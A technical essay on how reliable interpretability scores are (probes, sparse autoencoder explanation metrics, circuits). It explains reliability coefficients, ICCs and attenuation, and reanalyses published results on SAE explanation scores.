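# How far measurements of a model's internals can be trusted: reliability coefficients and tests against known answers

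## Measurements of a model's internals and the ways they go wrong

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output. An activation is the number or vector that one internal part of the network produces on a given input. Mechanistic interpretability studies activations, and the learned weights used to compute them, to work out how a network arrives at its behaviour. A language model has far too many activations to inspect by eye, so researchers use automated tools. Each tool comes with a score, such as the accuracy of a classifier, the fit of a written description, or the share of a behaviour that a few components account for. Researchers use these scores to compare models, methods and individual parts of a network. The scores can be wrong in several ways, and collecting more data fixes only some of them.

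### Four instruments

The simplest instrument is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Most probes are linear. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives their form as Wh + b, where h is the activation vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant. The probe picks the class with the largest result. In an example from *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the experimenters inject one of nine sentences into a language model's activations. A nine-way logistic regression then uses the activation at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one) to predict which sentence was injected. The score is the probe's accuracy on trials that were not used to train it.

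A probe can only find what the researcher thought to look for. Going through the neurons one at a time and noting what each responds to would avoid that, except that many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull those concepts apart. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

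activation ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The d's are fixed directions, and on any input nearly all the z's are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and its z is the latent's activation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines several SAEs, including one for layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. That SAE has 16,384 latents, about 160 of which are active at a time.

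Researchers hope that each SAE latent is a feature, meaning a direction or unit inside the network that stands for one property of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. SAE training guarantees neither, because its objective covers only accurate reconstruction with few active latents.

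Each latent needs a description of what it stands for, and with dictionaries this large, another language model usually writes it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) shows a latent that is active on phrases about returning, retreating and circling back. The model-written explanation describes it roughly as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often implying return or reversal.

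A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour. The standard example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. After "When Anna and Paul left the house, Paul handed the key to", the model should continue with "Anna". A researcher runs the model on this sentence and on a version with other names, then copies the activation of a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) from one run into the other. If the model's preference for "Anna" shifts substantially, the head is a candidate for the circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually judge the finished circuit by whether it recovers the model's performance on a set of such sentences.

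### From a feature to a score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure for giving a written explanation a numerical score. They studied neurons rather than SAE latents and used GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to score them. OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring explanation might do badly on unfamiliar text, since it only describes a correlation.

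Paulo and colleagues built a version for SAEs. They first run 10 million tokens of text through the model and its SAE, recording where and how strongly each latent is active. For each latent, an explainer model then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent is active, with the activating tokens emphasised, and writes a short explanation of the pattern. A scorer model uses this explanation to predict where the latent is active in a new set of passages. More accurate predictions give a higher score.

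The choice of passages already matters at the second step. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest examples tends to write concise, specific explanations that miss much of the latent's weaker activity. An explainer shown examples spread evenly over the range of strengths can write explanations too broad to mean much.

Four scores are common, and they differ in the scorer's task:

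- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction.
- In detection, the scorer sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not, and the score is the probability that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one (the AUC, for which chance is 0.5).
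- In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature, and the score is again an AUC.
- In purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept (0, 1 or 2, with the 1s discarded), and the score is the average precision, which is high when the passages with the concept come first in an ordering by the feature's activation.

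These are four different quantities, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. An explanation can score well on detection when it identifies the right sort of passage but the wrong word in it, and on fuzzing when it names the right words but misses the contexts. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which defined purity, found many features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with high simulation scores and low purity. Purity can also be high for a poor description. One feature in the study responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its description was just "belt". That description had high purity, although most sentences a person wrote about belts would fail to activate the feature.

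### Three faults

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well the explanations of a set of features fit. For each feature she collects the hundred passages that activate it most, draws ten at random, has a model write an explanation from those ten, and scores it. She then draws another ten and does it all again. (Van der Ben and colleagues ran this design with five draws.)

The units here, the things she measures and compares, are features. In another study they might be attention heads or whole SAEs, although *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" only for parts of a network that yield a single number on each input. Each draw gives one replicate, a repetition of the measurement under a choice that should not matter. Deciding which choices should not matter is partly a judgement call. Ten passages from a pool are plainly as good as ten others from the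 same pool. It is less obvious that web text and program code are interchangeable, because a feature may be specific to one domain, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, and then the change in its score is not noise.

The following invented figures show what the researcher might get for three features under three faults. The first replicate is before the slash and the second is after it.

| Feature | True fit | Random error | Stable error | Score of something else |
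|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.95 / 0.95 |

Under random error, B is the best feature on the first sample and the worst on the second. The researcher would notice the change as soon as she compared the two runs, and averaging over more draws would reduce the error.

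A stable error recurs in every repetition. Suppose B concerns program code and the scorer model handles code badly, so that B loses 0.20 each time. More draws would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong number. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab on the measurement of AI systems, compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer's error is milder, because adding the same amount to every reading preserves their order, whereas B's error puts it below C. Whether an error is stable also depends on what the researcher varies. If each replicate used a different scorer model, B's deficit could show up as disagreement between the runs. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scorer throughout, so any bias peculiar to that scorer would affect all their replicates alike.

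The score in the last column tracks a different property, how broad the explanation is. Real metrics have this flaw. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One common way to grade an explanation is recall, which here is the share of the neuron's activating pictures that contain the described concept. The explanation "pet" gets a perfect 1, but so does the broader "animal". Probes can have the same problem. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail to generalize to negated statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark's suspicion that the probes had picked up something merely correlated with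 truth in the training data.

Reliability is the share of a score's variance across units that would reappear in a new replicate. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects the property the researcher wants to measure. Random error lowers reliability, while the other two faults damage only validity (the replicates in those columns agree exactly). The line between those two faults is blurry, because a score with enough stable error ends up measuring the error. Still, a researcher who knows that her scorer is weak on code can replace it, whereas recall would not rank "pet" above "animal" even with a better scorer. Van der Ben and colleagues state that they study reliability, not validity, and that claims about validity require consistency first.

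### Where a known answer can come from

Comparing replicates does not reveal a fault that they all share. To find such a fault, the researcher needs ground truth, which is a correct answer known independently of the measurement being tested. There are four kinds of ground truth.

A researcher can build a known answer into the test. In the introspection experiment, the experimenters know the right answer because they planted the sentence themselves. The Stanford chapter does the statistical equivalent by simulating test-takers whose abilities have a known variance and checking an estimator against that variance.

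A researcher can also deliberately train a model to show some behaviour, so that interpretability methods have a known thing to look for. In this literature, such a model is called a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists criteria for these models, including that they show the behaviour reliably and remain about as capable as the model they came from. The researcher then knows the behaviour, but not necessarily which internal mechanism produces it.

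Labels are the easiest known answers to obtain. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* trains probes to predict the subject, verb and object of a sentence, which anyone can check against the sentence. But a label describes the input, and a network may not use everything that a classifier can extract from its activations. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) reports a similar criticism of probing, that a classifier may reach high accuracy by exploiting spurious correlations.

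Finally, the known answer can come from earlier human analysis. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tests its method on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small because researchers have already worked out that circuit by hand, and it treats their account as ground truth. Such a test is only as reliable as the earlier analysis, which was itself a measurement.

An ordinary trained model rarely offers any of the four. Barez and colleagues observe that developers choose the training procedure, which fixes how the model learns but not what it learns. Nobody planted the model's features or knows the full list of them. Labels cover the properties that people thought to annotate, but the network may rely on concepts people have no word for. Human analysis of circuits scales poorly to large models and complex behaviours. There may also be more than one right answer. Barez and colleagues give the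 example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures may also represent refusal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes the question of whether the field can develop a wider suite of networks with known explanations for validating its techniques.

### Four views and two questions

Researchers respond to this situation in four ways:

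- A score must first repeat, because a number that changes with an arbitrary draw of text cannot support a comparison between features or between SAEs.
- A score must recover features that somebody planted, because only a known answer can separate a right measurement from a consistent one.
- A score must fall when the answer is wrong or absent, because a metric that rates a bad explanation as highly as a good one is no evidence for either.
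- A trained model may have no single true answer, in which case neither agreement between replicates nor agreement with one answer key settles whether a measurement is correct.

They disagree on two questions. The first is whether researchers can correct for noise by estimating how strongly two noisy scores would correlate without it. If they can, an unreliable score is still usable for some purposes, and its repeatability matters less. The second is whether results on models with known answers hold for ordinary trained models. If they do not, an instrument could recover every planted feature and still give misleading results on the models people use.

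## Reliability coefficients and how noise sets their value

The theory of noisy scores comes from psychology. Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, treated an observed score as a true score plus an error, and used parallel versions of a test to measure reliability. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, calls these ideas the fundamental statements of classical test theory. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, apply the same model to numbers computed from trained neural networks:

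observed score = target value + noise

A unit's target value is the average score it would get over all the replicates a researcher could have run. If the units are features and each replicate uses a new draw of ten passages, a feature's target value is its average explanation score over all possible draws. The noise is the difference between the score from one draw and the target value, and it averages to zero over all draws. The target value can differ from how well the explanation fits, because averaging does not remove a stable error. Until the last part of this section, we assume there is no stable error, so the target value equals the true value.

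### Signal variance and noise variance

Let T be the variance of the target values across units and S the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise is unrelated to the target values and independent from one replicate to the next. Two replicates of the same unit are then

x₁ = t + e₁ and x₂ = t + e₂

Each has variance T + S. They have only t in common, so their covariance is T. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the expected correlation between replicates, which is the reliability:

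correlation of x₁ with x₂ = T / (T + S)

The covariance of one replicate with the truth is also T, but the truth has variance T and no noise. So the correlation is

correlation of x₁ with t = T / √(T × (T + S)) = √(T / (T + S))

With T = S = 1, the reliability is 0.5 and the correlation with the truth is 0.71. The correlation with the truth is higher because the truth has no noise, while a second replicate does.

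If target values and noise are both normally distributed, a score with reliability 0.5 ranks two randomly chosen features in the wrong order 25% of the time. With reliability 0.8, this happens about 15% of the time.

### Averaging replicates

Averaging K replicates leaves T unchanged and divides the noise variance by K. If ρ is the reliability of one replicate, the reliability of the average is

ρ_K = T / (T + S/K) = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

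This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Li and Ni credit to separate 1910 papers by Spearman and Brown. With T = S = 1, averaging four replicates raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.80 and the correlation with the truth from 0.71 to 0.89. Averaging sixteen raises them to 0.94 and 0.97, so the last twelve replicates add much less than the first four.

A researcher can also solve the formula for K, the number of replicates she needs to reach a given reliability. For a reliability of 0.9, she needs nine replicates if a single replicate has reliability 0.5, and 36 if it has reliability 0.2.

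Sometimes she has only one set of results. She can then compute a split-half reliability: divide the test passages into two random halves, score every feature on each half, and correlate the two scores across features. Each half-score is noisier than the full score, so she corrects the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula for K = 2, which gives 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.60 between halves becomes a reliability of 0.75 for the full set. Different splits give somewhat different answers. Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes as an average over all the splits, avoids that arbitrariness. For a total score made up of M items it is

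α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Splitting the test passages reveals only noise that differs between the halves. Both halves test the same written explanation, so if the explainer model was by chance given unrepresentative passages, both half-scores are lowered equally and the error is counted as signal. Repeating the whole procedure with a new draw of passages (test–retest reliability) would reveal this error, but it combines every source of noise into a single number.

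### Reliability depends on which units are in the sample

Reliability is a ratio that depends on both the instrument's noise and how much the features differ from each other. If we apply the instrument with S = 1 to features that differ less, so that T = 0.25, the reliability drops from 0.5 to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, even though each score is exactly as noisy as before.

The standard error of measurement does not have this problem. It is the standard deviation of the observed scores times √(1 − reliability), or √S, and it equals 1 in both cases above. The Stanford chapter gives an example from model evaluation. If benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is 1.58 points, and a 95% interval around one model's score extends about 3.2 points either way.

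So two studies can report different reliabilities for the same metric just because they sampled different features. A researcher could raise her coefficient by adding obviously uninterpretable features to the sample, which would increase T without making any score more accurate. Restricting the sample to the best features has the opposite effect. Suppose T = 1 and S = 0.25 over a whole SAE, which gives a reliability of 0.8. If T is only 0.05 among the most interpretable latents and S is unchanged, the reliability within that group is 0.05 / 0.30, or 0.17. Similarly, according to the Stanford chapter, benchmarks may have high overall reliability but barely separate the strongest models, which answer nearly every question correctly.

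### The intraclass correlation

A researcher does not know T and S, so she has to estimate them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) does this from two quantities. The mean square within units, MSW, is the variance among the K replicates of one unit, averaged over units. The mean square between units, MSB, is K times the variance of the unit means. On average MSW equals S and MSB equals KT + S, because the unit means still contain some noise. Subtracting one from the other therefore isolates KT, and the estimates follow:

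ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) × MSW)

ICC(1,K) = 1 − MSW / MSB

The first estimates the reliability of a single replicate, and the second estimates the reliability of the average of K replicates. The labels come from Shrout and Fleiss (1979). The first digit in each label gives the statistical model, here the one-way model, which treats a unit's replicates as interchangeable.

In the random-error example from the previous section, feature A scored 0.80 and 0.95, B scored 0.90 and 0.65, and C scored 0.55 and 0.70. The feature means are 0.875, 0.775 and 0.625, which gives an MSB of 0.032. MSW is 0.018, so ICC(1,1) is 0.28 and ICC(1,2) is 0.43. Three features are far too few for a precise estimate. Assuming normal distributions, the 95% confidence interval for ICC(1,1) runs from −0.80 to 0.97.

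For larger samples of N units, the standard error of ICC(1,1) is roughly

(1 − ρ) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) × √(2 / (K(K − 1)(N − 1)))

At a true reliability of 0.5 with two replicates, the estimate's margin of error is about ±0.3 with 25 features and about ±0.09 with 250. Van der Ben and colleagues aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and used five draws, which would give a margin of about ±0.06 at the same reliability. Sampling error is therefore a modest problem at that size but a serious one in a study of a few dozen attention heads.

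An ICC estimate can be negative, even though the ICC is a share of variance. If the units do not differ, MSB and MSW both estimate S, and MSB comes out smaller about half the time. Even if the true reliability is 0.05, a study of 250 features with two replicates gives a negative estimate about one time in five. Li and Ni give the exact distribution for normally distributed data. For ICC(1,K), (1 − estimate) / (1 − true value) follows an F distribution with N(K − 1) and N − 1 degrees of freedom. An F variable has no upper limit, so the estimate has no lower limit. Their own estimates, for scores of how hard images are to classify, went as low as −0.06.

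Van der Ben and colleagues also obtained negative ICCs when they redrew the example passages. On Pythia-160M, the simulation score had an ICC of −0.021, with an interval from −0.073 to 0.036, as expected if the reliability is at or near zero. The result for purity on Apertus-8B, the larger of their two language models, is harder to explain. Its ICC was −0.078, with an interval from −0.109 to −0.045. Chance is unlikely to produce an interval entirely below zero, so the data probably violate an assumption of the one-way model.

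### Shifts that move every unit

One possible violation is a shift common to all units. Suppose three features score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 in one run. In a second run a stricter scorer model takes 0.20 off each, leaving 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. There is no other noise. The common coefficients disagree completely about these six numbers:

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| Two-way ICC for consistency | 1.00 |
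| Two-way ICC for absolute agreement | 0.11 |
| One-way ICC | −0.60 |

The Pearson correlation is 1 because it measures each score relative to the mean of its own run, so adding a constant to every score in a run doesn't change it. A two-way ICC estimates the variance of such shifts, R, separately. The consistency version leaves R out and estimates T / (T + S). The absolute-agreement version counts R as error and estimates T / (T + S + R), which here is 0.0025 / 0.0225.

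The one-way ICC has no term for a common shift. The shift makes each feature's two scores disagree, which raises MSW, but it moves all the feature means together, so MSB stays the same. The coefficient ends up far below zero although both runs rank the features identically. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret their negative values as rankings that are less consistent than chance. A one-way ICC cannot establish that by itself, since a shift between draws could produce the same sign. (Their separate analysis of top-ranked features, which a common shift would not affect, is better evidence about rankings.)

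They use the one-way form here because each draw is a fresh random sample of passages, not a condition that anyone could reproduce. A corpus or an explainer model can be reproduced, so for those they report ICC(2,1). They describe these conditions as fixed, but in Shrout and Fleiss's scheme ICC(2,1) treats conditions as a random sample and counts shifts between them as error. Fixed conditions go with ICC(3,1), the consistency version.

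The right version depends on how the researcher will use the scores. If she ranks features within one run, a shift shared by all the scores doesn't affect the ranking, so consistency is enough. If she keeps every feature above 0.7, or compares her average with one from another paper, the shift can change the result, so she needs absolute agreement.

### Several sources of noise at once

An explanation score varies with factors such as the passages sampled, the scorer model and the corpus. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variance into one component for each source and each combination of sources. Researchers first estimate the components (a G-study) and then use them to plan later measurements (a D-study).

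For features scored on n_d draws by n_s scorer models, the reliability of the average for ranking purposes is

G = V_f / (V_f + V_fd/n_d + V_fs/n_s + V_rest/(n_d × n_s))

V_f is the variance between features. V_fd measures how much the effect of the same draw varies between features, V_fs measures how much the effect of the same scorer varies between features, and V_rest is the remaining variance. The formula omits shifts common to all features because they do not change the ranking. A coefficient for absolute agreement would include the variance from these shifts in the denominator.

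Take invented values of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.5:

| Draws | Scorers | Scorings per feature | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.71 |

Eight scorings give the highest reliability when the researcher spreads them over four draws and two scorers. With a single scorer, reliability cannot exceed 0.71 however many draws she takes, because averaging over draws doesn't remove that scorer's quirks.

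The theory does not specify which sources of variation count as noise. Li and Ni propose a rule to apply before looking at the data. A factor counts as noise if its setting is not part of the reported result and any setting could stand in for any other. If the setting is part of the result, as in "two-shot accuracy", or if there is doubt, each setting gets its own analysis. They reason that separating two settings that agree loses only some statistical power, while averaging two that disagree can hide a reversal. By this rule, the corpus is part of the question when a paper reports "detection score on Wikipedia", but reporting just "detection score" implies that another corpus would have done as well.

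### Correlating two noisy scores

Researchers often want to know whether two scores go together, for example whether features with high simulation scores also have high detection scores. Noise in either score weakens the correlation. Suppose the true values correlate at r, and the two scores have reliabilities ρ_x and ρ_y. If their errors are independent, the noise adds nothing to the covariance but enlarges both variances, so the expected correlation is

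observed correlation = r × √(ρ_x × ρ_y)

If two scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 between them appears as 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38. Squaring that to get the share of variance explained gives 14% instead of the true 36%.

This shrinkage is called attenuation. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives the effect and notes that increasing the number of observations does not remove it. With ten thousand features, the researcher would get a very precise estimate of 0.38. Spearman (1910) made the more basic objection that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how efficiently someone measured two things as on the things themselves. He corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by √(ρ_x × ρ_y), which can give badly wrong results when the reliabilities are poorly estimated.

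The formula also fails if the two scores share errors. Suppose a researcher computes simulation and detection scores from the same explanation, and that explanation is worse than usual by chance. Both scores drop together, and the correlation between them can come out too high. Li and Ni found that errors in two measures of how hard an image is to classify correlated at 0.28 when both measures came from the same training run. They recommend taking the two scores from different runs before correlating them.

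In some studies only one side is noisy. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, consider models that predict recordings of brain activity. Even a perfect model could not predict the noise in the recordings, so there is a highest correlation it could reach, called the noise ceiling. If the researchers average n repetitions, the ceiling is

noise ceiling = √(T / (T + S/n))

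This is the square root of the reliability, which is also the correlation between an averaged score and the truth. For brain recordings, the variances are taken over time points or stimuli instead of features. The same limit would apply to predicting explanation scores from, for example, how often each feature is active.

Forgetting the square root is a common mistake. Maier and colleagues cite work by van Bree and colleagues showing that researchers often treat split-half reliability as the highest possible correlation, when it limits the share of variance explained. If the reliability is 0.5 and a predictor correlates with the data at 0.6, the predictor reaches an impossible 120% of the mistaken ceiling of 0.5, but 85% of the correct ceiling of 0.71. Even the correct formula gives only an estimate of the ceiling, and Maier and colleagues find that the usual estimators set it too low in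 some settings.

### Agreement about the top features

Often a researcher only wants a shortlist, such as the ten most interpretable features to use for steering a model. She can then compare the shortlists from two replicates using top-k Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten with four features in common contain sixteen distinct features, so their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25.

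Random lists overlap a little too. If each list has k features out of N, they share k²/N on average. Putting that into the definition gives the chance value that van der Ben and colleagues use:

chance overlap = k / (2N − k)

For the top 10 of 250 features, two random lists share 0.4 features on average, and the overlap expected by chance is 10/490, or about 0.02. The lift is the observed overlap divided by this value, so a lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones. An overlap of 0.25 gives a lift of about 12.

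Lift can mislead when the lists are short. If two lists each contain the top 10 of 250 features, a single shared feature gives an overlap of 1/19 and a lift of 2.6, which is above the threshold of 2 that van der Ben and colleagues suggest. But two random lists of this size share at least one feature about a third of the time. Van der Ben and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over many pairs of replicates. The maximum lift also depends on the sizes of the list and the pool. It is 49 for the top 10 of 250 but only 19 for the top 10 of 100, so lifts from pools of very different sizes are not really comparable.

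Even when reliability is respectable, the top-scoring features can differ between replicates, because lucky errors have the most influence on selection at the top of the list. With 250 features and normally distributed scores, two replicates share on average only about two of their top ten features at a reliability of 0.5, and about five at 0.8.

Agreement between scorers that answer yes or no must also be corrected for chance. Suppose two scorer models judge the same 100 passages, each says "no" to 90, and they agree on 84. Two scorers answering at random with those frequencies would agree on an average of 82. The Stanford chapter recommends Cohen's kappa for such labels, which is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11.

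### Errors that repeat

Now drop the assumption that the target value is the truth. Let each feature's score also contain a stable error, with variance 3 across features and unrelated to the true fit. Keep T = 1 and make the noise small, S = 0.25. Two replicates now share both the truth and the stable error, so

correlation between replicates = (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 0.25) = 0.94

correlation with the truth = 1 / √(1 × 4.25) = 0.49

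The square root of the reliability is 0.97, about twice the score's actual correlation with the truth. The two differ because 0.97 is the score's correlation with its own long-run average, which here consists mostly of stable error. Averaging more replicates would raise the reliability towards 1.00 but the correlation with the truth to 0.50 at most. The square root of a reliability is therefore only an upper limit on a score's correlation with the truth.

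Split-half reliability, Cronbach's alpha, both kinds of ICC and the overlap of the top ten would also look good despite the error. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a benchmark whose alpha is 0.95 because it reliably measures how much of the test leaked into the models' training data.

A researcher can reveal a stable error by varying its cause, as with feature B and its scorer in the previous section. The Stanford chapter's example is a language model that judges pairs of answers and favours whichever comes first. Swapping the order of the answers makes its verdicts contradict each other. In the numerical example, suppose that the stable error comes from the scorer model and that other scorers have unrelated errors of the same size. With a different scorer for each replicate, the reliability is 1 / 4.25, or 0.24. The instrument's correlation with the truth is still 0.49, which now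 equals the square root of the reliability. Averaging over scorers would also reduce the error.

Even then, an error shared by all the available scorers would leave the reliability at 0.94. The Stanford chapter advises checking the scorers against a set of human answers to find such an error.

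## The view that a score must first repeat

Suppose a paper reports that one SAE has more interpretable features than another. A second lab scores the same two SAEs with a different set of ten passages per feature, and the order reverses. The first result then depended partly on which passages were used. Researchers who put repeatability first think nobody should interpret a score until it has been shown to hold under a change like this.

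The best argument for this view is that testing whether a score repeats requires no ground truth, so it works on ordinary trained models, for which nobody has an answer key. A bad result is also more conclusive than a good one, because a score's correlation with the truth cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A score with reliability 0.04 correlates with the truth at 0.2 at most, so no later evidence about validity can justify trusting a ranking based on one run of it.

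Interpretability researchers took the idea from psychological testing. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied psychometric reliability tests to metrics that grade saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's output. They found that a metric could rank saliency methods differently from one image to the next. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Data Requirements of Probing*, estimated how many examples a researcher needs to tell two probing set-ups apart.

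### Explanation scores under four changes

The most detailed test of explanation scores so far is the one by van der Ben and colleagues. They changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time:

- the corpus, with passages from the Pile (the mixed text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code
- the draw, with five random selections of ten passages per feature
- the explainer model, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
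- the wording, with the original explanation and three paraphrases, all scored on the same passages

The draw experiment on Apertus-8B had only 159 features, well short of the target of about 250. These are the resulting ICCs, with Pythia-160M before the slash and Apertus-8B after it:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
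| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that values below 0.5 are poor. Every value in the first two rows is poor, and fuzzing is poor in all four rows, though it does better than the other scores when the draw changes.

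The simulation column has the widest gap. Rewording an explanation hardly changes its score, but the score hardly repeats on a new draw of passages. This can happen because all the paraphrases of an explanation are scored on the same passages, so any peculiarity of those passages affects every version equally and the ICC counts it as signal. The ICCs of 0.86 and 0.93 therefore show that simulation scores are insensitive to wording, but much of that consistency may come from the passages rather than the feature.

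For one feature in Pythia-160M, the explainer used nearly the same words in all five draws, describing it as algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for scoring, and that comparing explanations for similarity will not reveal it. Their scoring method may have added to the noise. They define simulation token by token, but in their appendix they prompt the scorer for one number per text, and a correlation over a few texts is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens.

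The paraphrase result also has a weakness, because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them. On Pythia, when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation but dropped from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

The lists of top ten features follow the same pattern. For detection on Pythia, the lists from two paraphrases of the explanations share about nine features. For simulation, the lists from two draws share fewer than one on average, as random lists would. Someone who used one draw to pick ten features for a steering experiment would have picked almost entirely different ones using the next.

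### "Less consistent than chance"

The Pythia results do not support the phrase van der Ben and colleagues use for their negative ICCs, because the confidence intervals for simulation and purity both include zero. On Apertus, both intervals lie below zero.

But a shift common to all the features could have produced these values, and the published averages show a large one. The mean simulation scores of the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus, so the draws rank in the same order on both models.

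It is possible to allow for the shift. Let T be the stable variance between features, S the noise variance and R the variance of the five draw means. If every feature appears in every draw, the one-way ICC comes out at about

(T − R/5) / (T + S + 4R/5)

For simulation on Pythia, R is 0.057, and the average variance across features within a draw (T + S) is 0.072. If the features had no stable differences at all, the ICC would be −0.10. The reported value is higher than that, and solving for T gives 0.009. The reliability for ranking features, T / (T + S), is then 0.12. The same calculation for the other negative values gives:

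| Score and model | Reported ICC | ICC if features did not differ | Reliability for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| Purity, Pythia | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Purity, Apertus | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.01 |

So the rankings are about as consistent as chance, or slightly more. That is still very poor, but it doesn't require an explanation for why one draw would reverse the ranking from another.

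If each feature's passages were drawn independently at random, the mean over 239 features should vary by only about 0.02 between draws, but the actual means differ by up to 0.65. Something must have changed for all the features at once, and in the same way for both models. One possibility is that a shared random seed picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of passages, so some draws had stronger passages for all the features.

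The shift does not change the rankings, but two labs that each used one of these draws could report mean simulation scores of 0.52 and −0.12 for the same SAE.

### Does the SAE matter less than the procedure?

The main claim of van der Ben and colleagues is that the choices in the scoring procedure account for more variance than the design of the SAE. They compared three designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and a standard SAE) and estimated these percentages, again with Pythia first:

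| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

(The main text gives some different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation.)

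The last column of percentages is not really comparable to the others. A new corpus can raise one feature's score and lower another's, but features in one SAE have no counterparts in another, so the design can only show up as a difference between averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score ranges from 0.655 to 0.688 across corpora and from 0.657 to 0.678 across designs. The sizes of these ranges are nowhere near a ratio of 60 to 1, so the percentages seem to reflect mostly changes in individual features' scores. Most of those changes cancel out when a researcher compares two SAEs by averaging over hundreds of features. This study mainly measured reliability with features as the units, whereas she is comparing SAEs.

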